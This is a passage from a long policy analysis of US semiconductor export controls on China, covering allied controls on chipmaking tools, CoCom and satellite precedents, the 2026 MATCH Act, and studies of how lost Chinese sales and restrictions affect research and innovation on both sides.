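They had good reason to expect it. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to impose controls similar to the American ones. The deal was confidential, but the Dutch government announced its plans in March and published the rules in late June. Japan also introduced controls that year. European equipment exports to China began to climb in early 2023. In the Commission study, the effect on equipment was small at first and grew much stronger about eight months after an American rule, which for the October 2022 rule means around June 2023.

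CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late 2024 analysis by Gregory Allen, gives more direct evidence of stockpiling. It uses the financial reports of the six largest equipment makers, three of them American. The American firms' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, which suggests that Chinese buyers were not mainly replacing American machines. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought, and many of the machines were probably still waiting to be installed.

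Stockpiling cannot easily explain the whole increase, though. The Commission study finds a larger increase after the November 2023 round (74 percent) than after the October 2022 round (28 percent), even though the Dutch and Japanese controls were already in place by November 2023. Late deliveries of earlier orders may account for some of this. But ASML still earned nearly a third of its revenue in China in 2025, a year after its chief executive predicted a slowdown. Either Chinese factories had a lasting need for the machines, or they still feared new controls.

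ASML dominates European equipment exports, and it makes lithography machines, which no large American firm offers. A Chinese factory that cannot buy an American etching tool cannot use a Dutch lithography machine instead. Much of the 139 percent European increase must therefore come from higher demand, whether for stockpiles or new factories, and not from customers switching away from American suppliers. Japan is a better place to look for switching, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with American toolmakers.

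Some of the "foreign" suppliers were American companies, which kept their sales while the United States lost the factory work. CSIS found that the three American toolmakers' sales in China rose from 1.1 times the value of American equipment exports to China in 2016 to 3.1 times in 2024. At the 2024 ratio, about two-thirds of the machines came from factories outside the United States. KLA, one of the three, told investors in 2020 that a new rule would affect the tools it made in California, but it also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Singapore's 94 percent increase in the Commission study thus probably includes machines that American firms had stopped shipping from home.

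Applying the foreign direct product rule more strictly can close that route for American firms, and Washington has moved toward doing so since 2022. According to people in the industry who spoke to CSIS, Chinese customers have responded by asking suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep American citizens out of their supply chains.

Even if stockpiling explains most of the increase, it still weakened the controls, because Chinese factories put some of the machines to uses the controls were meant to prevent. SMIC imported more deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, an older type than the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines it could not buy. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that SMIC used them to make Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip and even some 5-nanometer chips.

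Both studies favor coordination with allies, but for somewhat different reasons. Bonnet and colleagues worry that unilateral rules divert trade. Allen argues that half measures are the worst choice because they give China nearly all the incentive to do without American technology while denying it comparatively little. If he is right, a nine-month gap between the American rule and the allied ones is damaging even if the allies eventually agree.

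### CoCom and the Soviet Union

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried to prevent such gaps through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a standing body that met in Paris from 1949 to 1994 and agreed on lists of technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was an informal arrangement without a treaty. It included Japan and most of NATO, and had 17 members by the end. During the Korean War, the members created a second group, ChinCom, whose restrictions on China were stricter than those on the Soviet Union, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2023). CoCom absorbed ChinCom in 1957.

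Lind and Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, argue that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members concentrated on a narrow list of militarily important goods. But the list was hard to keep narrow. In the late 1970s the US Defense Department began to focus on the know-how behind products as well as the products, and drew up a list of 15 broad areas that included software, sensors and computer networks. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States urged its partners to tighten restrictions on personal computers, though *The Economist* observed that anybody could buy them "at a thousand different places".

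Members could ask for exceptions, and during the détente of the 1970s there were thousands each year. The United States used them heavily. The Nixon administration allowed an American company to sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped improve the guidance of Soviet missiles. Enforcement also varied. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only the United States controlled what happened to its goods after the first foreign buyer had resold them.

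In the most notorious violation, Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track. American intelligence analysts discovered the new propellers in 1987. Toshiba had at first refused the Soviet request but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

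The sale was worth $17 million. Members of Congress put the damage at $30 billion, but Merton notes in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that this figure rests mainly on the assumption that the United States would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines. The true cost is unknown, but even a thousandth of that estimate would exceed what the two firms earned.

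Nobody has isolated CoCom's effect on the American lead. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated that controls on electronics contributed to a lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later used leaked Soviet documents to calculate that theft and illegal purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. But in 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet chip industry was still eight or nine years behind, and thought export controls were only "possibly" a reason. The estimates may differ partly because copying a chip for a missile is much easier than building an industry that can mass-produce it.

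The CIA put more blame on Soviet management, and most later analysts have agreed. Soviet factory managers had production quotas, and installing an unfamiliar machine could make them miss the quota. They had few direct links to suppliers in other industries and no competitors. Merton cites a 1975 survey taken years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Many of the machines stood unused, and 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. Soviet engineers who did copy a Western chip or factory usually found that the West had newer technology by the time they finished.

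Chinese companies have no such trouble. They compete at home and abroad, and they learned enough from foreign firms to dominate solar cells and electric-car batteries. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the controls on China are doubly weak, because restricted technology gets through and its buyers know how to use it. They also doubt that Washington can rely on its partners. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Soviet army was also stationed in the middle of Europe, whereas the Netherlands faces no direct threat from China.

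These are good reasons to expect friction among the allies, but weaker reasons to expect the controls to fail. China's ability to absorb technology also makes each machine it obtains more useful to it, which a supporter of controls could cite as a reason to tighten them. CoCom tried to restrict goods that many firms made, and by the 1980s some were on sale in ordinary shops. EUV machines, by contrast, come only from ASML, which has never shipped one to China.

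### Satellites and the American market share

In 1999 the United States restricted exports of commercial communications satellites, which its allies continued to sell. Congress had moved the satellites from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's munitions list after evidence that American satellite firms had helped Chinese engineers improve their rockets. This put satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons. Under ITAR, one American part could make an entire foreign satellite require an American license.

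The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, designed an "ITAR-free" satellite without parts from the U.S. munitions list. Its customers could launch it on a cheap Chinese rocket without U.S. approval. One such satellite, Chinasat 6B, went into orbit for a Chinese operator in 2007.

American market share fell steeply, though estimates of how far vary with the measure and starting year. Lind and Mastanduno report a drop from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. CEPA gives nearly the same shares of industry revenue and puts American losses at more than $500 million a year. Merton reports a much larger fall in the commercial satellite market, from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005.

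The export rule caused only part of the decline. In the late 1990s American firms were building two large satellite networks for mobile phones, Iridium and Globalstar, and this work would have ended under any export policy. Demand for communications satellites then fell after the telecom crash of 2001. Even in a good year, operators order only a few dozen large satellites, so a handful of contracts can change a country's share by several percentage points. The best evidence that American firms lost business because of the rule is that buyers chose ITAR-free satellites, which were marketed as having no American parts.

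The restriction did largely shut Chinese rockets out of the market for launching Western satellites, because most of those satellites still contained American parts. But China could still buy satellites, and the main losers were American manufacturers.

A law signed in January 2013 allowed the president to undo the change, and in 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list. The ban on exporting them to China remained. The American share has since recovered to about 50 percent, though this took much longer than the six years in which it was lost. Merton credits the recovery mainly to policies that encouraged private space companies, so easing the export rule was probably not the main cause.

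American technology firms had similar trouble in other fields. Around the start of the internet age, foreign companies were displacing American software makers until Washington lifted its controls, according to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*. In *H200: a perspective on export control failures*, Lewis recalls that officials also restricted fast computers in the 1990s and had to keep raising the performance threshold as comparable machines became available abroad. He expects controls on AI chips to end the same way. In both of his earlier examples, however, foreign firms could already make a good substitute or soon would. Europe's satellite makers were also ready to compete in 1999, whereas no firm outside the United States now sells a chip that matches Nvidia's best.

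### The MATCH Act and the allies

The allies still restrict equipment sales to China less than the United States does. The Netherlands has restricted some DUV machines since 2023, and Japan has its own list of controlled equipment, but each government decides for itself what to cover. South Korea had no comparable controls when Lind and Mastanduno wrote in 2025. Japan had resisted extending the restrictions to chipmaking chemicals, a major export to China. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed to their controls only "under significant duress". The second Trump administration then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron staff from maintaining machines in Chinese factories.

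The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would replace this persuasion with a deadline. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their machines directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would cover more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do.

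ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to a Dutch newspaper report summarized in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the US bill could end the company's Chinese business and that his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was working with France, Germany and the European Commission to stop it. If it passes, he intends to consider European countermeasures and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report cited in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026).

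The objections have not slowed the bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip export bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By December 8 the House had put the MATCH Act into its annual defense bill, and Bloomberg reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). Sjoerdsma planned to cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington that week (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026).

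The surge in European and Japanese exports is the best argument for the bill. A rule that binds only American toolmakers leaves China free to buy from their competitors, and diplomacy in 2023 was slow enough for Chinese factories to stock up. Unlike a ban on new sales, the ban on servicing would also affect machines already in China, because a stockpile would lose value over time without visits from ASML's engineers.

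The United States has tried to impose its rules on allies before, with poor results. In 1982 the Reagan administration extended its sanctions to European firms that were supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. "We have been deeply wounded by a friend," Margaret Thatcher said. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfill their contracts, and the sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

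The foreign direct product rule gives Washington more leverage now, and the Dutch government may comply even if it protests. But each time Washington uses that leverage, foreign toolmakers have another reason to stop using American parts, as the satellite makers did. Japanese and Dutch firms cannot make that change quickly, so the harm to the United States would come later than the benefit.

The deadline could also give Chinese chipmakers time to order machines and spare parts before the new restrictions apply. They have known about the bill since April, and if it becomes law they could have another 150 days.

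## What lost sales do to Western firms and their research

Critics of export controls argue that when American chip companies lose sales in China, they have less money for research, which shrinks the American lead. The argument is most persuasive in industries where designing a product costs a lot and making another copy costs little. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, describes this pattern in *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023).

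Suppose a chip costs $1 billion to design and $1,000 apiece to make. A company that sells a million of them has to charge at least $2,000 each to cover its costs. If it loses a quarter of its sales, it has to charge $2,333, which may drive away more customers. The worst case in CSIS's *Collateral Damage* is a "death spiral" in which lost sales reduce research, weaker research makes the products less competitive, and sales fall again. This is a serious worry because China bought 31 percent of the world's chips in 2022, more than half of that from American firms.

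But a company that loses Chinese customers may find others, or it may protect its research budget by paying its shareholders less. Even if its research does slow down, the rival's may slow down more.

### Lost sales and missing customers

The most detailed evidence on sales comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examines what happened to American suppliers after BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two related lists, one for military buyers and one for organizations whose use of American goods BIS could not verify.

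The economists first looked at how suppliers' share prices moved after BIS listed one of their customers, using 250 cases from 2010 to 2022 that involved 156 suppliers. They predicted each supplier's return from its usual relationship with the wider market, then subtracted that from the actual return. Over the 20 days after a listing, the shares did 2.5 percent worse than predicted. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and multiplying by 156 suppliers gives a total of about $130 billion. The total may be too high if the largest suppliers, which have the most value to lose, depend less on any one Chinese customer. *Collateral Damage* attributes the whole total to the chip controls of October 2022, but the total covers listings from 13 years and several industries.

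The economists then used company accounts to compare 126 affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. Relative to these firms, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent, their headcount by 6.6 percent, and their operating profit by a quarter of its average. Banks also lent them less and charged them more.

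These effects are large considering that, on average, only 9.4 percent of the affected firms' customers were Chinese, though some, such as Huawei, were probably much bigger than the rest. The suppliers also gave up more business than the rules required. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones in China. Some may have feared that an unlisted customer would pass their goods to a listed one, or that BIS would list it next. If most of those customers were harmless, the suppliers lost the sales without any gain in American security.

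How the study selected suppliers may have made the effects on company accounts look larger. When BIS listed several parts of the same Chinese company at different times, the main comparison kept a supplier only if its shares had fallen most after the first listing. This removed 17 of the 156 suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues got similar but less precise results when they included them.

The suppliers also did not find replacement customers in the United States or in allied countries during the next three years. However, the study counts customers, and a supplier can make up for a lost buyer by selling more to its existing ones. Revenue fell, so the affected firms did not manage this on average, but a company can do so easily if its existing customers all want more.

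The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the study in January 2026. The abstract of this version no longer gives the $130 billion total. It adds that Chinese firms were quicker to rearrange their supply chains but also incurred costs in doing so, and that the American firms bore the larger costs.

*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that after Washington restricted exports to Russia in 2014, affected American firms also exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Russia was a much smaller market than China, so the lost Russian sales alone seem unlikely to explain this. The paperwork and legal risk may have discouraged some firms from exporting.

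### Why market value is a poor measure of research

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years. If investors discount future profit at 8 percent a year, a loss of $857 million in market value corresponds to about $69 million less profit every year from then on. The company can cover that loss by cutting either dividends or research, and its share price might fall by the same amount either way.

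Crosignani and colleagues found no significant change in capital spending, on items such as buildings and machines. They did not report research spending, and capital spending is the nearest thing they measured. In Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), they take the result as a sign that the controls hurt short-term profit more than long-term investment. This is less reassuring for a chip designer like Nvidia than for a company with large factories, because Nvidia leaves manufacturing to TSMC and spends much of its research budget on engineers' pay. Some of the employees that affected firms lost may have been researchers.

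If the affected firms had cut all their costs in line with sales, their profit would have fallen by about the same percentage as revenue. It fell roughly three times as much, so they must have kept up a good deal of their spending. Research may have been part of that spending, since American accounting rules generally make firms deduct research costs from profit in the year they spend the money.

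### A model of complete decoupling

In *Decoupling Risks*, written for ITIF, Long (2025) estimates what American chip firms would lose if they could sell nothing to China, a scenario Long makes clear goes far beyond actual policy. American firms supplied 50.7 percent of China's $151 billion chip market in 2024, so complete decoupling would have cost them about $77 billion in the first year, or 24 percent of their worldwide revenue.

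Long estimated who would take over those sales by removing American firms from the world market for each type of chip and dividing their Chinese sales among the remaining countries in proportion to their market shares.

| Firms based in | Sales gained in the first year |
|---|---|
| South Korea | $20.6 billion |
| European Union | $15.3 billion |
| Taiwan | $14.1 billion |
| Japan | $12.3 billion |
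| Mainland China | $9.1 billion |
| Other countries | $5.3 billion |

The gains add up to the whole American loss, which means Long assumes that other suppliers replace every chip and China loses no supply. In that case, decoupling would have costs but no benefits. The model gets this result because it leaves out the foreign direct product rule, which limits such replacement. Full replacement is most plausible for memory, where South Korean firms would take over $16 billion of the $20 billion in lost American sales. It is much less plausible for the best AI chips, which have no foreign equivalent.

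Long then assumes that American firms would go on spending 17.7 percent of their revenue on research, as they did in 2024:

lost research = 17.7% × $76.7 billion ≈ $13.6 billion a year

That would be a cut of 24 percent from the $56 billion they spent in 2024. Long considers the assumption of a fixed share cautious, since firms usually spend a smaller share of their revenue on research when revenue falls. But the high fixed costs that make lost sales so damaging also give a company a reason to protect its research. Designing the next chip costs the same whether a company sells a million or 750,000, and a company that spends less may have no competitive chip to sell. A highly profitable firm is therefore likely to cut other things first, while a weaker one may have to cut research.

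The effect on the lead depends heavily on the size of the cut. If a new generation of chips takes three years to develop and the work slows in proportion to the budget, a 24 percent cut would delay it by nearly a year. ITIF also models a milder case, based on the Entity List, in which American firms lose a tenth of their Chinese revenue. Research spending would then fall by about $1.4 billion, or 2.4 percent, and the delay would be less than a month. The earlier calculation of China's lag suggested that doubling the American advantage in compute would put Chinese models five to nine months further behind. A delay in chips isn't directly comparable to a delay in models, but the milder case would have to be badly wrong for lost research to outweigh a gain of that size.

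### What happened to research budgets

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, examines research spending at the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks. Schumacher used what managers told investors to sort the companies into those affected by export controls and those unaffected. He then compared each group's research spending in the two years before a restriction with its spending in the two years after.

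After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, research spending rose by about 30 percent at affected and unaffected companies alike. Patent filings rose by 21 percent at the affected companies and 12 percent at the others. After the October 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68 percent at the affected companies and 27 percent at the others. Patent offices publish filings after 18 months, so Schumacher could not yet compare patents for 2022. In the calls with investors, he found no manager who blamed the controls for a decline in innovation.

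The controls did not necessarily cause the 68 percent increase. They covered the most advanced chips and the tools for making them, and the AI boom raised demand most for those same products. Schumacher offers this demand as one explanation, along with government subsidies, the firms' strong market positions and their continued access to the world's most advanced customers. Without the controls, the affected companies might have raised research spending by 80 percent, or by the same 68 percent. Schumacher also chose companies that were in the index in September 2024, near the end of the period, which tends to leave out firms that had shrunk or failed by then.

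The study is therefore weak evidence that controls are harmless in general, but it is better evidence against a death spiral. In a death spiral, research spending at the affected companies would stagnate or fall, but their spending grew quickly during a boom that coincided with the controls.

Several other studies did find harm. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, matched firms affected by the Entity List with similar unaffected ones and compared how the two groups changed. They found that the listings reduced innovation among American suppliers. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* also reports a decline in innovation, along with a 2.9 percent fall in the suppliers' share prices, close to the New York Fed figure.

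These results are compatible with Schumacher's. The companies he studied are among the largest in the chip industry, and many could replace Chinese revenue with sales to AI developers. A typical supplier to a listed Chinese company might make radio parts or industrial machinery and have no similar surge in demand to make up for lost sales. A small firm is also more likely than a large one to need the bank loans that became scarcer after a listing.

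Restrictions can also hurt research without reducing sales. In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024) found that American restrictions in a technology field reduced patenting by American firms with Chinese collaborators, as well as by Chinese firms with American ones. If these firms patented less because they had lost research partners, a subsidy to offset lost sales would not fully repair the damage.

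### Nvidia's missing Chinese sales

Nvidia has lost more in China than almost any other American company. Before the April 2025 restriction, Chinese companies had bought nearly $18 billion of its H20 chips. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, H20 sales were about $50 million, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. Washington was willing to license the H20 by then, so some of the collapse came from Beijing discouraging buyers.

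Nvidia's total revenue doubled over the following year.

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Data center revenue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $51.2 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion |

Nvidia expects about $130 billion in revenue for the quarter ending in January 2027, assuming no sales of AI processors to Chinese data centers. Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, attributes the forecast to Colette Kress, the finance chief and interim chief executive since Jensen Huang stepped down.

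Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. If that is a yearly figure and Nvidia could win all of it, Chinese sales would add $12.5 billion a quarter, or 11 percent, to Nvidia's current revenue. Its quarterly revenue grew by more than that, $19.6 billion, between the July and October quarters of 2026. In ITIF's scenario of complete decoupling, American chip firms together would lose $77 billion in the first year, much less than Nvidia's current quarterly revenue.

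A shortage of money does not seem to be holding back Nvidia's research either. The company made a profit of $65.3 billion in the October quarter and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It expects operating expenses, which include research, of about $11 billion next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Its forecast for the same quarter a year earlier, which was a week shorter, was $6.7 billion. At its current profit margin, $12.5 billion of Chinese sales would bring in about $7 billion of profit. Nvidia could already spend that much more on research every quarter by cutting its payments to shareholders by about 25%. If it chooses not to, it probably would not increase research spending because of Chinese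 revenue.

### What a sold-out company loses

In November 2025 Nvidia's chips for cloud companies were sold out. When a company can sell everything it makes, each chip it ships to China is one it cannot ship to someone else. As long as output is fixed, a ban costs it only the difference in price:

lost revenue = chips withheld × (price in China − price elsewhere)

Suppose Nvidia could sell 100,000 chips in China for $33,000 each, or sell them to American cloud companies for $30,000 each. A ban would then cost it $300 million, rather than the full $3.3 billion value of the Chinese order. If the prices were equal, it would lose nothing. The chips would also go to American AI developers instead of their Chinese competitors, which is what supporters of the controls want.

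Smuggled chips sell at high prices, so Chinese buyers might well pay more. But large legal shipments would bring those prices down. Chinese demand could also let Nvidia raise its prices everywhere, at the expense of its American customers.

Over a longer period, output can grow. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, so the company can evidently arrange more production when it expects more customers. It would probably order more still if it could count on sales to China, but its suppliers' ability to fill those orders would depend on scarce memory and factory capacity that the rest of the industry also wants. Older chips may use production lines that are in less demand, so selling them to China need not reduce the supply of newer chips to other customers.

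Being sold out also did not protect Nvidia from a sudden change in the rules. When Washington stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, chips already in production were hard to redirect because buyers elsewhere had little reason to want them.

The largest possible loss would come later, and its size cannot be estimated from the 2026 accounts. If spending on AI falls, Nvidia will again have chips to spare, and by then its former Chinese customers may have rewritten their software for Huawei's processors. A company that expects this would be right to value Chinese customers at more than the revenue they bring in this year.

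Most chip companies have never been in Nvidia's position. Qualcomm supplied Huawei with advanced phone chips until Huawei began making its own with SMIC, and *Collateral Damage* warned that this could cost Qualcomm more than $10 billion of revenue in 2024. Micron's revenue fell 49 percent in fiscal 2023. The same paper suggests that China's ban on Micron's chips that year contributed, but the ban can explain only a little of the fall, because it came in May, when most of Micron's fiscal year was over and memory prices had already collapsed worldwide.

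### Absolute losses and relative position

In the published debate *Back & Forth 5*, Marco Macchiavelli, a co-author of the New York Fed study, draws from it the broader conclusion that export controls hurt the companies whose technology they are supposed to protect. He calls the controls a "self-inflicted wound" because they reduce American leverage over China and push it toward independence. He accepts that Chinese theft of American technology is a serious problem, but would rather protect intellectual property and keep the trade. He is also wary of using subsidies to make up for the lost sales, because the money may go to inefficient national champions, and he considers Intel one of them.

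Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS replied that he was measuring the wrong thing. They accept that controls cost American firms sales and profit, but argue that what matters is how those firms stand relative to their competitors. The main danger, they say, is that foreign firms will sell China what American firms are barred from selling. China could then reach the frontier sooner and return to world markets with products that displace American ones. Bonnet and colleagues measured an increase in European, Japanese and Singaporean equipment exports, which suggests that foreign firms are making such sales. Girishankar and Borman therefore want allies to impose the same controls.

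The lead is a relative quantity, so the $130 billion alone does not show whether it has grown. But measuring it that way does not automatically favor the controls. Suppose an American company has $100 billion in revenue and spends 15 percent of it on research, while a Chinese competitor has $10 billion and spends 20 percent. The American research budget is $15 billion and the Chinese one is $2 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. If a control then moves $5 billion of sales from the first company to the second, the American budget falls by 5 percent, to $14.25 billion, while the Chinese budget rises by half, to $3 billion, and the ratio drops to 4.75 to 1. If no competitor had picked up the lost sales, the ratio would have dropped only to about 7.1 to 1.

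In this example, the competitor's financial gain matters far more than the American company's loss. Coordination with allies cannot prevent that gain, because Huawei needs no foreign government's permission to sell chips in China. The controls on equipment and memory do more to limit the gain. A larger research budget is also less useful to a company that cannot buy the machines needed to make its designs.

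Macchiavelli concedes that there is "little to no empirical evidence" on how strongly controls push China to innovate. Girishankar and Borman answer that Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency came before the controls, and that the question is whether China would have advanced faster without them. They believe the controls have given the United States more time, but that this is valuable only if the country uses it to invest and innovate.

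## How restrictions change innovation in the restricted country

Economists' measurements of whether American restrictions push Chinese firms to innovate seem to contradict each other. Firms that lost access to certain American products after 2007 filed 41 percent more patents, while firms that Washington put on the Entity List in the 2010s filed 10 percent fewer. Separating the firms that a restriction hits directly from the firms that could supply them resolves much of the contradiction.

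### Why denial can speed innovation up or slow it down

Suppose a Chinese toolmaker must spend $300 million to develop an etching machine and would earn $1 million on each one it sold. If Chinese factories can buy a better American machine, they may buy only 20 a year from the local firm, which would need 15 years to recover its money. If Washington bans exports of the American machine and the factories buy 100 local machines a year, the firm would need only three years. Investors who would have rejected the project may then fund it.

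A toolmaker also learns what is wrong with its product by selling it, because some faults in a new machine appear only after months in a factory. But few factories will risk their production on an unproven machine when they can buy a proven one. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Beijing pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy domestic chips, but most were reluctant because foreign chips were generally better. Export controls gave these companies their own reason to buy domestic products. Even a company that can still import may start ordering from a local supplier in case Washington cuts it off next.

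Restrictions also give the Chinese government more reason to subsidize the firms they target. Hayakawa and Yang (2025) found in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* that publicly traded firms received about 23 percent more in subsidies in the year they went on the Entity List.

But innovation needs imports. A chip designer needs software, and a toolmaker needs lenses, valves and sensors that it may have been buying abroad. Engineers may lose American colleagues who know things that aren't in any manual. A firm that sells less because its products have got worse also has less money for research.

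Export controls affect Chinese firms differently from tariffs. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, found that Chinese firms more exposed to American import tariffs filed fewer patents. A tariff shrinks the market for Chinese products, whereas an export control enlarges the home market for any Chinese firm that can replace the missing import.

An export ban can speed up innovation in the restricted country while leaving its factories with worse equipment for years. Suppose Chinese toolmakers would need 15 years to match a foreign machine with imports and eight years without them. A ban would nearly double the pace of Chinese innovation, but for eight years Chinese factories would have a worse machine than they could have bought abroad. After that, they would have a domestic supplier that Washington could not cut off.

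### The 2007 rule

The most detailed evidence that controls spur innovation comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It examines a June 2007 BIS rule that required a license for certain dual-use products if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Many American exporters could not tell which Chinese firms had military ties, so they avoided the trade altogether.

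A 2006 draft of the rule covered 77 product categories. After industry objected, BIS reviewed the products' military importance, how much of each the United States exported, and whether China could buy them elsewhere. It dropped 18 categories and kept 59. Using data from 2000 to 2013, the economists compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59.

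Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. Their imports of these products from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so foreign suppliers did not make up for the American ones, as European and Japanese toolmakers may partly have done after 2022. The affected firms also did more research:

| Outcome | Change relative to comparison firms |
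|---|---|
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Applications related to controlled products | +65.1% |
| Other applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on applications | +30.4% |

The figures come from separate estimates, so the total rose by slightly less than either of its parts. The increase in unrelated patents suggests that firms did more than copy the missing component. For example, a manufacturer that cannot buy a particular sensor may redesign the whole product to work without it. Private firms drove the response, which grew over the six years after the rule.

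The firms that supplied the affected companies changed in a narrower way. Their patent applications related to controlled products rose by 361 percent, while their other applications did not change significantly. The percentage is so large because these suppliers had hardly patented in those fields before. These applications rose from roughly 2 to 9 a year for every 100 firms, a modest increase of about 90 a year across the 1,321 suppliers in the study.

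The supplier result is also less reliable. The tax records that show who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the same firms had been suppliers since before 2007. A firm that tried to replace an American product and failed may have lost its customers by 2014 and dropped out of the data, while one that succeeded would be in it.

The result for the importers could partly reflect a boom in electronics. Electrical machinery was the largest category among the controlled products, while the dropped products were more often ordinary machinery or optical and surgical instruments. Hayakawa and Yang note that Chinese makers of computers and telecommunications equipment patented more than other industries between 2007 and 2011, often for strategic reasons. To account for such differences, Liu and colleagues also matched each affected firm with a similar one, taking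 industry into account. The increases in patents and inventors remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

### What patents show

A patent application shows that a firm claims to have a new technical idea, but not that the idea works in a factory or that anyone would choose the product over an available foreign one. In China, firms can also apply for a utility model, a cheaper kind of patent for smaller improvements, which the patent office grants without a full examination. Liu and colleagues counted utility models together with ordinary invention patents. They found that invention patents the office later granted also rose after 2007, so minor or copied ideas probably do not explain the whole increase.

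Even a good patent may cover something the country could import before the restrictions. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, measured how often Chinese and American patents cite each other. In industries where the two countries' technologies were further apart, Chinese firms filed more patents but had lower profits and productivity. The economists call this "reinventing the wheel". Xiong and Chen, researchers at two London universities, also argue that patenting by Chinese high-tech firms surged under American controls, but that the firms' financial returns and technical independence remained limited.

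Reinventing an existing product is mostly waste in economic terms, but it is more worrying for a government that wants to keep a lead, because the country that reinvents the product no longer depends on the original supplier. A rise in Chinese patents may therefore be a sign that the United States is losing leverage, even if it overstates how quickly China is approaching the frontier.

The 2007 study does not establish whether the additional patents led to lasting productivity gains. The rule also made the affected firms somewhat smaller, as their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group.

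### When Washington targets a company

The Entity List restricts nearly everything American that a particular company might buy, and its effects look different. A World Bank study by Cao and colleagues matched Chinese firms added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with firms that had similar patenting records. The listed firms' invention patents fell by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent when weighted by how often later patents cited them. The study also found less patenting among American firms with Chinese partners.

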